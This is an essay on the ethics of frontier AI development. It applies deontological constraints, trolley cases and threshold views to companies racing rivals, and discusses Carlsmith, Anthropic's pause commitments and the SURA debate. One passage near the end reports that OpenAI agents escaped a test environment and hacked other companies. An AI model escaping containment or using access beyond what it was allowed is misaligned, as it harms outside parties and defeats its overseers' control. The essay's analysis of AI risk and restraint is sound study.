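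John and colleagues give a counterexample to any theory based only on whether people's prospects get worse. Carolina, a mercenary, fires into the air so that her bullets will come down on a crowd of civilians. She then regrets it and throws them her bulletproof vest. She can't tell who will put it on, so the vest lowers each person's risk by as much as her shots raised it. Nobody's prospects are worse than before, yet she has clearly done something terrible. This is partly because she meant to kill, which AI developers do not. But she could also have thrown the vest without firing, and some developers may likewise be able to reduce risk without first adding to it.

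### Safety work without the dangerous system

Hill makes a similar point with three buttons. A safe button gives you as much pleasure as a martini. A deadly button gives you the same pleasure but causes one expected death in a nearby town. A rescue button prevents one expected death there, and you can press it with either of the others. If you press it with the deadly button, the town is no worse off than if you had pressed nothing, but you have acted wrongly because you could have got the same pleasure from the safe button.

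Deigan says that a benefit can justify a harm only if producing the benefit requires that harm or one at least as bad. A doctor may amputate your leg to save your life, but may not amputate it for a modest personal benefit and then save your life through an unrelated procedure. Barry and Cullity partly agree. They say that someone who could avoid imposing a serious risk cannot justify imposing it by using the money saved to do more good for others.

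So if A could do all its safety work without building, everyone could complain that A had raised their risk from 12% to 17% by building. Pointing out that the risk would have been 20% if A had done nothing would not answer that complaint.

A developer may be partly right to reply that it can't do the same work from outside, because it needs advanced models to study and revenue to pay for the research. But the defence can fail even if outside work is much less effective. The table shows what happens if A can achieve only some of the eight-point reduction without building.

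| Reduction in B's risk that A can achieve without building | Total risk if A does only that | Total risk if A builds and does all the safety work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% |
| 2 points | 18% | 17% |
| 3 points | 17% | 17% |
| 5 points | 15% | 17% |
| 8 points | 12% | 17% |

If A can achieve more than three of the eight points without building a system, everyone is safer if it doesn't build one. A therefore has to show that building makes its safety work at least five points more effective, because a smaller improvement would not make up for the danger from A's own system.

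It also matters whether A *could not* do the work without building or merely *would not*. John and colleagues describe a miserly person who knows that he will give to charity only if he first behaves badly enough to feel guilty. Actualism, the view that people should take their own future behaviour as given when deciding what to do, may imply that he should behave badly. But he could simply donate, and the people he harms would be right to tell him so. A's founders are in the same position if they could run a research institute but would lose interest without a leading product to sell. They have a better excuse if they would gladly run the institute but nobody will fund it.

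The same question arises in Case 2 if A has another way to make B drop out, such as paying B or promising to stop too. A could then get rid of B's system without building its own, and the risk would be zero. If A built anyway, it would add all 15 points itself, just as Ned's neighbour adds a full trip's worth of toxin when he could have paid Ned and stayed at home.

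## Whether preventing a greater catastrophe can justify breaking the rule

Suppose that A can make B drop out only by building its own system, and that doing so would break the rule against doing harm. In Case 2, A would commit a serious wrong, but B would otherwise commit a worse one, because B's system carries a 20% risk of killing everyone and A's carries 15%. Someone who hates to see the rule broken might therefore want A to build its system.

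### One wrong to prevent a worse one

Robert Nozick raised this puzzle, now called the paradox of deontology, about constraints in general. If it matters so much that nobody violates people's rights, why refuse to violate one person's rights when that would prevent several violations by others? Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, wrote of "a distinct air of paradox" around deontological views, even though they match much of what people ordinarily believe.

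In Case 2, A would be committing one rights violation to prevent a bigger one, because B's staff are people and would be acting wrongly. Most trolley cases fit this description less well. A runaway trolley can't violate anyone's rights, so someone who kills one person to stop it from killing five prevents five deaths but no violations.

The usual reply is that constraints give each agent a reason concerning its own conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) points out that parents have special obligations to their own children that other people don't share. Few people think a father should neglect his daughter to get two other fathers to look after theirs. Similarly, A has a duty to avoid endangering people through its own conduct, not a duty to minimise the danger that all companies create.

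This shows that constraints are consistent, but many people still find them unattractive. The encyclopedia mentions a "narcissistic flavor" in this much concern with one's own agency, which is close to Persson's complaint about self-indulgence. The reply is also incomplete, because sometimes all the violations would be the agent's own. Suppose A expects that if it doesn't release one dangerous system now, commercial pressure will make it release two later. If A only wanted to minimize its own violations, it would release the one now. To forbid that, a deontologist has to say that the constraint concerns what A does now and not its record over time, and it isn't obvious why the present should matter more.

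Frances Kamm's argument starts from the moral status of the potential victims. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her book *Intricate Ethics* explains her view with a bystander called Joe. Suppose morality allowed someone to violate Joe's rights in order to protect two other people from the same treatment. Kamm thinks that all three would then have a lower moral status, including the two who were rescued, because others would be permitted to violate any one of them to prevent more violations. If morality protects Joe, more people may actually suffer violations, but all three keep the higher status, which Kamm calls inviolability, because a person's status depends on what others are permitted to do to them.

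Shelly Kagan objects that this counts only one side of a person's status. A morality that protects Joe makes everyone less violable but also less *saveable*, since nobody may do what it takes to rescue the other two. Kagan asks why inviolability should matter more. Bruns (2021) distinguishes two puzzles. The first is how it can be rational to care about a value and yet refuse to promote it. Kamm can answer this, because killing Joe doesn't promote inviolability. The second is how anyone can think it appropriate, when severe harm awaits many people, to care about anything except reducing it. Bruns answers that our moral standing takes priority over what might happen to us, which is the claim Kagan doubts.

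Kagan's objection is harder to answer in Case 2 than in Joe's case. Joe suffers so that other people can escape, whereas A would endanger the same people it was trying to rescue. Each of them would give up some inviolability and gain five percentage points in their chance of survival. Plenty of people would accept that trade if offered it.

Some deontologists try to avoid the paradox by denying that wrongs to different people add up, since no single person suffers the total. But if wrongs don't add up, harms presumably don't either, and then there is no more reason to save five people than to save one. This reply also wouldn't work against A, which doesn't depend on adding anything up across people, because the risk to each person falls.

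### The bystander and the captives

Most deontologists accept some killings that save more people, and a developer might hope Case 2 is one of them. In Foot's original trolley case, the driver must run over either five people or one. He kills someone whichever way he steers, so a rule against killing doesn't require him to steer toward the five. Judith Jarvis Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch, who lets five people die if she does nothing and kills one if she turns the trolley. Most people think she may turn it.

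They also think she may not push a large stranger off a bridge to stop the trolley with his body, although this too would kill one and save five. A common explanation is that pushing the stranger uses him. The rescue depends on the trolley hitting him, whereas turning the trolley would save the five even if the man on the side track got away. A does rather well by this standard, because B drops out in response to A building a system, not in response to the system killing anyone, and A's plan works best if the system never kills anyone.

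The explanation is open to objection. In the interview *Frances Kamm*, Voorhoeve (2009) and Kamm discuss a version of Thomson's case in which the side track loops back towards the five, so that the trolley would still kill them if the one man's body didn't stop it. Many people who object to using anyone as a mere means think it is all right to turn the trolley even in this version. Kamm suggests that turning it has its own purpose, to remove the threat coming at the five from the front. A doesn't need this refinement, since nobody's body plays any part in its plan.

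The bystander's case differs in other ways too. She redirects a trolley that is already moving, whereas A would start another. She has only a few seconds and one switch, while a company has years to look for alternatives. A company can also profit from the AI it builds, but the bystander has no financial interest in her choice.

Thomson later decided that the bystander may not turn the trolley. In 2008 she added a third option, turning the trolley onto a track where it would kill the bystander herself, which few people would choose. Thomson argued that someone who won't sacrifice her own life has no right to sacrifice a stranger's, just as someone who won't give her own money to charity may not steal a wallet and donate the contents. She thought that turning the trolley onto the stranger was wrong even if the bystander couldn't sacrifice herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of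 Philosophy, Fitzpatrick replies that the trolley case is exceptional in a way that ordinary theft is not. He argues that morality can't demand that people sacrifice their own lives, but that the reasons to minimise the damage remain.

Thomson's criticism applies to AI developers even though they would die too if their system killed everyone. They chose to take that risk and are well paid for it, and their willingness to risk their own lives gives them no claim on anyone else's. Most real companies also have something like Thomson's third option, which is to give up the business and spend everything they have on stopping their rivals. Fitzpatrick's defence wouldn't excuse a company for refusing to do this, because closing the company wouldn't kill its staff.

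Jim's case looks closer to a developer's. A captain offers to free nineteen captives if Jim shoots a twentieth. The man he shoots would have died anyway, just as B would have endangered everyone whom A endangers. Deontologists disagree about such cases. Some distinguish causing a death from hastening one that is about to happen, and they would permit the killing. Those who object to using people would forbid it, because the one death is the means of freeing the others. On that second view, A does less wrong than Jim, because Jim's plan, unlike A's, requires someone to die.

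A's position is much weaker than Jim's in other ways. The captain has made Jim an offer, with his men lined up and ready to fire, while A has only a forecast of what B will do. The captives in Williams's story also beg Jim to accept. Jim did not help bring about the execution, whereas a company may have helped create the danger from its rival if its own progress made that rival hurry. The numbers of people at stake are also very different.

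| | Deaths the agent causes | Deaths the agent prevents | Prevented for each one caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jim | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Thomson's bystander | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| A in Case 3 | 400 million expected | 640 million expected | 1.6 |
| A in Case 2 | 1.2 billion expected | 1.6 billion expected | 1.33 |

Jim's twenty include the man he shoots, since the captain would have shot him too, and A's figures in Case 2 likewise count everyone whom B would have endangered. Ratios alone don't determine whether an act is justified, because pushing the stranger off the bridge also saves five for one. But a developer that compares itself to Jim is using a twenty-to-one rescue to defend something closer to four to three. The comparison would be fair if A's system carried a 1% risk and B's carried 20%.

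### Repairing what one has begun

A developer that has already sped up AI can also argue that, because it helped create the danger, it has a special duty to put things right, and that it can do so only by continuing to build.

Hanna's poisoner, who can still warn the man about to drink her tea, should plausibly do that before she saves five drowning strangers. *Letting Climate Change* explains this by saying that people owe special duties to those they have wronged. The duty holds even if she meant no harm. If someone else had mislabelled the jar and she thought the arsenic was sugar, she should still go back once she found out. The duty also doesn't require certainty. Suppose she is only 75% sure that she put arsenic in the pot, and the five strangers have certainly swallowed some. Unruh's intuition is that she may still leave them and hurry back to pour the tea away, though Unruh admits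 that so much concern with one's own acts is hard to justify.

The researchers who developed RLHF fit this description quite well. They meant no harm, and they can only guess whether they brought advanced AI forward by a week or four months. On Unruh's view, they may still owe something extra to the people they endangered.

Companies can also have such duties, because they persist over time. Unruh's example is a city council that bought cheap, faulty railway switches years ago. If the council doesn't replace them, it lets itself do harm. A pressure group that could have persuaded the council to replace them, but had no part in buying them, merely allows harm. By the same reasoning, an AI company still has duties arising from its earlier models after a new chief executive takes over.

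But the poisoner may not run over an innocent man on the road to deliver her warning, even to save five people. Unruh concludes that the reason to stop one's past acts from harming people is stronger than the reason to help strangers, but weaker than the reason not to do harm now. So A should put repairs ahead of other good works, such as using its models to look for new medicines. It should warn rivals about flaws in methods it has published, withdraw what it can, and pay for defences. But A's guilt about its first system doesn't entitle it to build another that might kill everyone, even if that is the only repair left.

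One important difference is that the man on the road wasn't going to drink the tea, whereas almost everyone A's new system would endanger is already in danger from its old work. If the man were one of the five, and would die of the poison unless she got through, running him over to save the other four would be much more like what Jim does. This helps A, but the argument doesn't depend on repair, since a company that had never worked on AI could also make it.

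In another of Hanna's cases, an agent has started something that will kill five people. She then presses a button that will save them but kill someone else. A second button would cancel the first, saving the one but letting the five die. Hanna thinks a deontologist should tell her to press the second button, because it would be odd to forbid her to start a killing but let her continue when she could easily stop. Unruh sees a case for not pressing it, because the five are now safe and the second button would put them back in danger.

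A would face this choice if it had half finished its system and B had already dropped out. Cancelling might bring B back, so A may have a better reason to finish than it had to begin. Still, returning would be B's own choice, and A might be able to keep B away by holding the unfinished system in reserve instead of releasing it.

Unruh also asks whether the agent may disable the second button in advance, so that she can't change her mind. Companies do something similar when they sign contracts or take on debts that they can meet only by continuing to build. Unruh thinks the doctrine doesn't clearly settle the button case, but she has a simpler case that seems more useful here. Someone who tends to drive home drunk should book a taxi before she goes out, even if giving the fare to charity would have saved a life. Likewise, a company that knows competition will tempt it to skip safety tests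 should bind itself in advance to run them.

### How many lives are enough

An absolutist would say that none of this matters, since A may not break the constraint whatever the consequences. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", and whether to follow it is an actual policy question for AI. Most people reject such a rule even when much less than the world is at stake. If torturing one innocent person were the only way to find a nuclear bomb that would kill a million, many would think that a morality forbidding it was mistaken.

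Threshold deontologists hold that constraints apply until enough is at stake. Larry Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) describes the version that the legal philosopher Michael Moore defends. In Moore's view, one may not kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but doing so becomes permissible, and perhaps mandatory, if it would save enough people.

In its simplest form the threshold is a fixed number of lives, *T*. Breaking the constraint is permissible if

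lives saved − lives taken ≥ *T*.

In Case 2 the left-hand side is 1.6 billion − 1.2 billion, or 400 million expected lives. If *T* is a thousand, or even a million, A passes easily. But a threshold of a thousand would also permit killing a billion people to save a billion and a thousand, which hardly anyone would accept. A fixed threshold has this problem because it doesn't depend on how much harm the agent does.

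A sliding threshold does take account of it, because it rises with the seriousness of the wrong. The simplest version requires the agent to save at least *k* lives for each life taken:

lives saved ≥ *k* × lives taken.

This restates the earlier weighing rule, with *k* in place of the weight on harm done. A's system would replace one with a 20% risk, so A may build it only if its risk is at most 20% divided by *k*.

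| Lives A must save for each life it takes (*k*) | Highest permissible risk from A's system |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 1.33 | 15% |
| 5 | 4% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% |

A may therefore build under a fixed threshold, because the numbers at stake are so large, but not under a sliding threshold with *k* at 5, because its system is nearly four times as dangerous as that threshold allows.

Alexander objects that any threshold is arbitrary. Why a thousand lives, and not nine hundred or two thousand? *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) summarizes his objection as the charge that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary", adopted to escape counterexamples. Kagan similarly demands that whatever explains the constraint also explain why it gives way where it does. If the explanation is that people are inviolable, it's difficult to see why the thousandth life would make a difference.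 A defender could answer that the duty to rescue people grows with the number in danger and eventually outweighs the constraint. That would make thresholds less mysterious, but it wouldn't determine where they lie.

How much this matters for A depends on the deontologist's view of *k*. Someone who can't decide whether *k* is 5 or 5,000 can still be sure that Case 2 fails. But someone who thinks *k* is close to 1 when the same people are endangered and rescued has a problem, because A is permitted to build if *k* is 1.3 but not if it is 1.4, and nobody could defend so fine a distinction.

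Alexander also objects that an agent could reach the threshold by putting more people in danger. Suppose that killing an innocent person would be permissible to save a thousand lives, but only 999 are at risk. You could endanger one more person, then kill the innocent person and save everyone else. An AI company could do this without meaning to. If *k* is 5, A's 15% system is impermissible when B's risk is 20%. But if A's progress frightens B into abandoning its safety tests, and B's risk rises to 75%, A's system becomes permissible because A made the world more dangerous. To prevent this, the threshold must exclude any danger that the agent created, much as a moralized baseline gives A no credit for safety work it already owed.

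It is also unclear what happens above the threshold. If only consequences matter there, a company could claim that the rule never applies to its work on AI, since the survival of humanity is always at stake. B could claim the same by pointing to an even more careless company, C. A threshold can avoid this problem if it excuses a particular act that prevents a particular disaster, rather than suspending the rule for everyone who works on something important.

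### When everything is at stake

In 2019 Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defended a general argument that might seem to free A from the constraint. As Mogensen reports in *Staking Our Future*, their principle is that when enough value is at stake, constraints tend to be insignificant in comparison, so people ought simply to do what is best. Human extinction would kill everyone now alive and destroy the whole future, so the stakes could hardly be higher.

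Mogensen thinks the principle is false. In T. M. Scanlon's example, Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match. The total enjoyment at stake grows with the audience and has no upper limit, yet many people think we should rescue Jones no matter how many people are watching. A large total is therefore not enough to decide what we ought to do.

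This is a good objection to the principle, but it doesn't count against A. Each viewer would lose an hour's entertainment, whereas Jones is in agony. In Case 2, A would lower each person's risk of death by five percentage points, which isn't trivial to any of them.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give a later, more cautious version of the argument in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They say that people ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifices are comparatively minor and there are "no serious side-constraints". They have in mind decisions such as where to give money or which career to pursue. They deny that their view would justify the guillotine if the French Revolution had good long-term effects, because constraints as serious as the one against killing are plausibly absolute or nearly so, and because France could have become a liberal democracy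 without the Terror. A company using their argument would therefore have to show that taking a 15% chance of killing everyone doesn't violate a serious constraint.

A could appeal to a blog post, *In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity*, which points out that moderate deontologists already let high stakes override even the most serious constraints. That is true, but how high the stakes must be remains in question, and larger stakes help A only if that threshold is fixed. Counting future people multiplies the expected losses from both A's system and B's. If 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, B's system puts 2,000 trillion expected lives at risk and A's puts 1,500 trillion at risk. A's building therefore saves 500 trillion expected lives, which would satisfy any fixed threshold. Under a sliding threshold, which depends on the ratio between the two risks, A gains nothing from the size of the future,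 because the ratio is still 1.33, as it was with 8 billion people.

A might answer that people who never exist have no rights, so future generations add to the good it does without adding to the number of people it wrongs. That may be right, but by the same reasoning the benefit to future generations would outweigh almost any crime against the living, including executions by guillotine, and Greaves and MacAskill don't accept that.

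Very large stakes also make it harder to justify doing nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that thresholds can apply to permissions as well as prohibitions, so the permission to put one's own projects first ends when the consequences of using it are bad enough. If A decides not to build because the constraint forbids it, A can't then move into another business and ignore B.

### How wrong A can be

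All this assumes that A's figures are correct. In Case 2 its advantage is only five percentage points, and the table shows that small errors in the figures would be enough to erase it.

| What A got wrong | Risk if A builds | Risk if A stays out | Effect of building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 20% | 5 points lower |
| A's system is a third more dangerous than A thought | 20% | 20% | none |
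| B's system is a quarter less dangerous than A thought | 15% | 15% | none |
| A's system is 10% more dangerous, B's is 10% less dangerous, and B had only a 90% chance of building | 16.5% | 16.2% | 0.3 points higher |
| A's system is twice as dangerous as A thought | 30% | 20% | 10 points higher |

Three errors of 10% are enough to reverse the case for building, which would then add 24 million expected deaths. If the risk from A's own system is twice A's estimate, building adds 800 million. A deontologist would leave A even less room for error. If *k* were only 1.2, the risk from A's system could be no higher than 16.7%, so underestimating that risk by more than a tenth would remove A's justification.

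Real estimates are far less precise than this. Greaves and MacAskill cite two collections of estimates of near-term extinction risk, which run from around 1% to 50%. Some errors don't matter, because if both systems are twice as dangerous as everyone thinks, A's is still safer by the same ratio. But A does have to compare the two systems correctly, and it knows far more about its own than about B's. Companies also keep their most advanced work secret from each other.

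Wrongly staying out can be just as deadly as wrongly building. If A wrongly stays out in Case 2, 400 million more people can be expected to die. A consequentialist would consider the two mistakes equally bad if they led to the same number of deaths, but anyone who accepts the constraint would consider wrongly building worse, because A would then have exposed everyone to a danger it created, without justification.

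A is also more likely to make that mistake because it will make money only if it concludes that it should build. Other companies are making the same calculation. Suppose that five careful companies could each build the same system, which is in fact slightly more dangerous than B's, and their estimates of the danger scatter around the truth. Four may see the danger and decide not to build. The fifth builds because it has underestimated the risk the most. So if A finds that other careful companies have looked at the same evidence and held back, it should suspect that it has underestimated the risk.

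## What the rule would require of AI companies and their staff

No employee of an AI company decides alone what it builds. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, where he wrote about the dangers of advanced AI. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its models, and he published his reasons. He agrees with the company's critics about most of the danger, but thinks someone who holds these views may still work there.

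### Carlsmith's case for joining

Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit chance that AI will destroy humanity's entire future. He says that Anthropic could cause human extinction or play an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities. The best plan he can describe is either to get lucky or to have weaker AIs solve the problem. But people will struggle to check those AIs' work, and some of the AIs may be working against their makers.

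He concludes that no private company should be able to impose this kind of risk on every living person, and that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify it. He thinks even an entirely selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years for safety research to catch up. The only viable justification left is that someone else will build superintelligence anyway, and he notes that people can abuse this one too, for instance if they mostly want to be involved in building it.

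He favours what he calls capability restraint, which means using coordination and enforcement to ensure that nobody builds superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely. Without such restraint, he doesn't think that Anthropic should shut down on its own, or that people who worry about AI should refuse to work there. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. A leading company can study the most advanced models, show the public how they misbehave, and argue for regulation with unusual credibility. He admits that the comparison is tricky because it depends on what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He also distrusts any argument that relies on the company doing good at a crippling commercial cost. He says a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race and turn to advocacy or to safety research that anyone can use, and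 he wishes he were more confident that it would do so.

Some people think the structure of the race is a reason to stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, they end up worse off than if both had cooperated. AI companies may be in this position if each would rather build than let only the others build, though all would prefer that nobody built. According to some decision theories, you should cooperate with an opponent who reasons as you do, because you will both make the same choice. On this view, a careful company should stop building, because that is the policy it wants every company to follow.

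Carlsmith replies that some companies in the race, and some that might join it, apparently intend to push ahead whatever anyone else does. They don't reason as a careful company does, so a careful company's decision to stop would be no evidence of what they will do.

This is a good reply about a rival that has already made up its mind. It is less convincing about rivals that say they would slow down if others did, and several have said something like this since he wrote. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that the industry may have to pace development so that society has time to adapt. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk also responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal for a slowdown. Such statements are easy to make, but they suggest that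 the leading companies may influence each other's choices even if some other company would never cooperate. How long the leaders could pause together would then depend on how far behind that company is. If it is two years behind, they could pause for more than a year without losing their lead.

Carlsmith's reply also does not affect the constraint against doing harm. Franz may not torture his prisoner even if his refusal would have no influence on Hans.

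### The case for stopping

In autumn 2026 the argument centred on a proposal called SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). As Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), people who think their AI company is being reckless should quit immediately and tell the world's media and governments why. Scott Alexander opposes the proposal. He wants to keep open what he calls plan C, in which the safety-minded companies race ahead, use their lead to make a very powerful system safer, and release it just before less careful rivals release theirs. Buterin thinks plan C amounts to the same thing as the plans of people who openly want their own side to dominate, because both groups believe that they are the good guys and should therefore reach powerful AI first.

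Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, considers it deontologically evil to build something that might kill everyone. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that stopping is the obvious choice and that anyone who carries on needs a very good reason. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) goes further. He thinks people on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever their competitors do.

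Häggström finds this principle obvious, but it has two readings. If A's duty is to delay the world's destruction, whoever causes it, A should build in Case 2, because B is more likely to destroy the world than A is. If A's duty is only to avoid being the one that destroys the world, A should stop. But that duty is the constraint against doing harm, which Häggström's opponents think can be overridden.

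Critics of Anthropic often compare its work to murder. They argue that if several people are planning to kill Bob, you can't join in just because your attempt is slightly less likely to succeed. Defenders answer that a surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on someone who would otherwise die, and the critics reply that the surgeon has to ask for the patient's consent. Defenders also point out that nuclear weapons endanger everyone, yet many people who want all countries to give them up don't think one country should do so alone.

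Suppose a gunman is about to take a shot that has a 20% chance of killing Bob, and he will put his gun away only if you take a shot that has a 15% chance of killing him. Bob might well want you to fire, so his case is less clear than it looks. Firing at Bob is repugnant partly because in real life you could warn him, call the police or tackle the gunman, and partly because Bob should have a say. Both points apply to AI companies, which can usually do something other than build dangerous AI and could at least tell people plainly about the danger.

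The two sides also disagree about speeding up AI. Mowshowitz objects that advancing capabilities leaves less time to prepare. Some critics treat advancing capabilities as something a decent person doesn't do, whereas Carlsmith treats it as a downside to weigh against benefits. He thinks parts of the AI safety community have been too scrupulous about safety work that might also advance capabilities, although he sees arguments on both sides.

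A ban on anything that speeds up AI would forbid too much. It would cover even public warnings that AI could be powerful enough to destroy the world, since these have probably attracted some investors. And by Foot's and Woollard's tests, a company that only makes its rivals hurry usually enables harm at most. It makes more sense to apply the constraint to building and releasing a dangerous system, and to weigh acceleration against the benefits of the company's work. Acceleration should weigh heavily if, as Barry and Øverland argue, enabling harm takes more justification than allowing it. To justify speeding up AI by a year, a company would then need a benefit larger than the harm this enabled.

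### The company's act and the employee's

Some of A's employees may be acting permissibly even if it is wrong for A to build. Carlsmith says that a new employee usually strengthens whatever an institution is already doing, which is the main reason not to work for a harmful one. But a particular job can work against what the institution is doing. He knows people doing safety work at companies he considers worse than Anthropic, and thinks their work is beneficial and permissible. He bases his view that it is permissible mainly on his intuitions about these people, and doesn't try to prove it.

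The differences between jobs partly support him. Capabilities researchers help to build the dangerous system, so if the company does harm by releasing it, they plausibly share in doing that harm. They can justify their work only if the company can justify building the system. Safety researchers can have a justification even if the company has none, because their work may make the system less dangerous. But their work can also help to get the system released. Suppose that without a new safety researcher, A has a 90% chance of releasing a system with a 5% risk of killing everyone, for an overall risk of 4.5%. She cuts the system's risk to 4.9%, but her results may also reassure the managers who decide whether to release it. The table leaves aside any effect on B.

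| Chance of release once she joins | Overall risk from A's system | Effect on expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.41% | 7.2 million fewer |
| 91% | 4.46% | 3.3 million fewer |
| 92% | 4.51% | 0.6 million more |
| 95% | 4.66% | 12.4 million more |

If a safety researcher's work makes release just two percentage points more likely, it does more harm than good. To know whether she is helping, she therefore has to ask what managers do with her results and whether they have ever held back a system because of them.

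Carlsmith helps write the document that describes how Anthropic's models should behave. He acknowledges that most of the existential risk from misaligned AI may come from models that don't follow such a document, and improving its contents would do little to reduce that risk. He still thinks the work is worth trying, partly because a model could also do great damage while following badly chosen instructions.

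People in policy jobs don't build AI systems, so they contribute to the danger mainly by winning the company weaker laws or more trust than it deserves. They reduce the danger if they get governments to restrain the whole industry. Whether their work is defensible depends almost entirely on what the company is lobbying for.

One commenter on Carlsmith's post complained that it reads like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith ignored the option of campaigning against the company or for an international treaty. Carlsmith does discuss working for restraint from outside, but says it isn't always better, because companies are well placed to share evidence of danger and support regulation. Leaving can also attract attention. Jacob Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026), who complained that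 Coxon hadn't told readers what to do about the danger. Hubinger, who agreed with Coxon but stayed, said publicly that Anthropic had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Staff can therefore speak out without leaving, although it took Coxon's resignation to prompt Hubinger to do so.

### A test for harmful jobs

Someone who has to decide about a particular job could use the procedure in 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*. The organisation's default advice is not to take a job that directly causes significant harm, even for the greater good. For harder cases it suggests these steps:

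1. Compare the benefits with the harms, including hidden ones such as damage to your character or reputation, or making such jobs more acceptable to others. If the harms are larger, refuse.
2. If you are highly confident that the benefits are at least 100 times as large, they plausibly outweigh moral rules against the work. (People may prefer a figure between 10 and 1,000, depending on their moral views.)
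3. If the benefits are larger but fall short of that, ask whether you would be harming people as a means to your end, whether they haven't consented, whether someone is being exploited, and whether the arrangement is unjust. If the answer to any of these is yes, it's probably best to refuse.

The organisation adds that benefits two to five times as large as the harms may be enough if the harm is only a side effect. Company A would fail even this looser standard. In Case 2 it prevents only 1.33 expected deaths for each one it causes, and in Case 3 only 1.6. The people it endangers also haven't consented.

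For an employee, the result depends on how she counts the harm. Suppose the safety researcher is one of ten thousand people who share responsibility equally for A's system. Her share of a 4.5% risk is 36,000 expected deaths, so she would need to prevent about 3.6 million to reach a ratio of 100 to 1. She does so easily if her work has no effect on whether A releases the system, but falls just short if it makes release one percentage point more likely.

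Suppose she counts only the harm that would not have happened without her. A capabilities engineer whom A could replace tomorrow then does almost no harm, and the good done by even a modest donation to charity would be more than 100 times as large. Franz would also pass the test if he gave away his wages, because Hans would have tortured the prisoner anyway. To avoid these results, the test has to count a person's share in what the company does, not just the difference she makes.

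The figure of 100 is open to challenge too. 80,000 Hours describes it as a rough impression of what philosophers think, and says that it assumes certainty about the harms and benefits. In real life, people should demand a higher multiple, because an unusually large estimate of a benefit is probably too high, especially if they gain money or influence by believing it. Hardly any careful developer could meet such a standard, however, so applying it might leave AI to people who don't care about standards at all. That doesn't show that the standard is mistaken, since following a correct moral rule can have bad results. But no multiple can correct for a bias of unknown size, so it might be better to ask whether well-informed people with no stake in the company, who are less likely to share its biases, agree that its work makes everyone safer.

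80,000 Hours also discusses joining a harmful industry to improve it. It advises caution and consulting outsiders first, and considers such a job easier to defend if it doesn't involve doing the harm directly. This favours policy and safety roles over capabilities research. The organisation's tentative list of jobs that people probably can't justify includes weapons development.

### What a company would have to do

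Even deontologists who think the constraint against doing harm can be overridden should expect a company that relies on this to meet demanding conditions. The arguments about harm, replaceability and offsetting support five such conditions, and Anthropic's record in 2026 gives some idea of how hard they are to meet.

The rule allows a company to go ahead only if it has no less harmful way to get the benefit, as Deigan's view requires. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes an alternative in which a leading company would stop capabilities research, or at least stop training more advanced models, and move the staff to alignment and existing products. It could start again if no other company followed. During the pause it would still have customers and advanced models to study, which are the main reasons given for why safety work has to happen inside a company that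 builds AI.

Amodei's objections to pausing, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", are weaker against Irving's plan, under which the company resumes if its rivals carry on. Short pauses are feasible, since OpenAI paused training after its agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios. Amodei also concedes in a footnote that a company can influence its rivals without being in the lead, though less powerfully. So Anthropic would have to show that the extra influence from leading is worth the extra danger, and it has given little evidence so far.

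The company should also commit to conditions for stopping before competition makes stopping painful, like the drinker who books a taxi before going out. Any limit on risk has to cover all its releases together. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that in November critics cited this change. The new policy makes an exception for when Anthropic has no significant lead, which is just when the temptation to cut corners would be greatest. Amodei's promise to stop if nobody can build AI safely leaves the decision to the company's judgment.

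Anthropic has since taken some voluntary steps. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei calls this "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. The wait could get longer over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

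Häggström finds the 14 days almost laughably short. Even if humanity is still six generations of models away from losing control, the waits would add only 84 days in total. He had compared Amodei's earlier proposal to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks 85 km/h would have been more accurate. Still, if a year's delay would cut the risk by two percentage points, 84 days would prevent about 37 million expected deaths. Amodei himself suggests that the law should require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which would add about 12 to 18 months over six generations. Anthropic won't adopt this longer wait alone. Its six-week delay shows that it can give up part of its lead without any guarantee from its rivals, but because such delays are voluntary, it could skip the next one.

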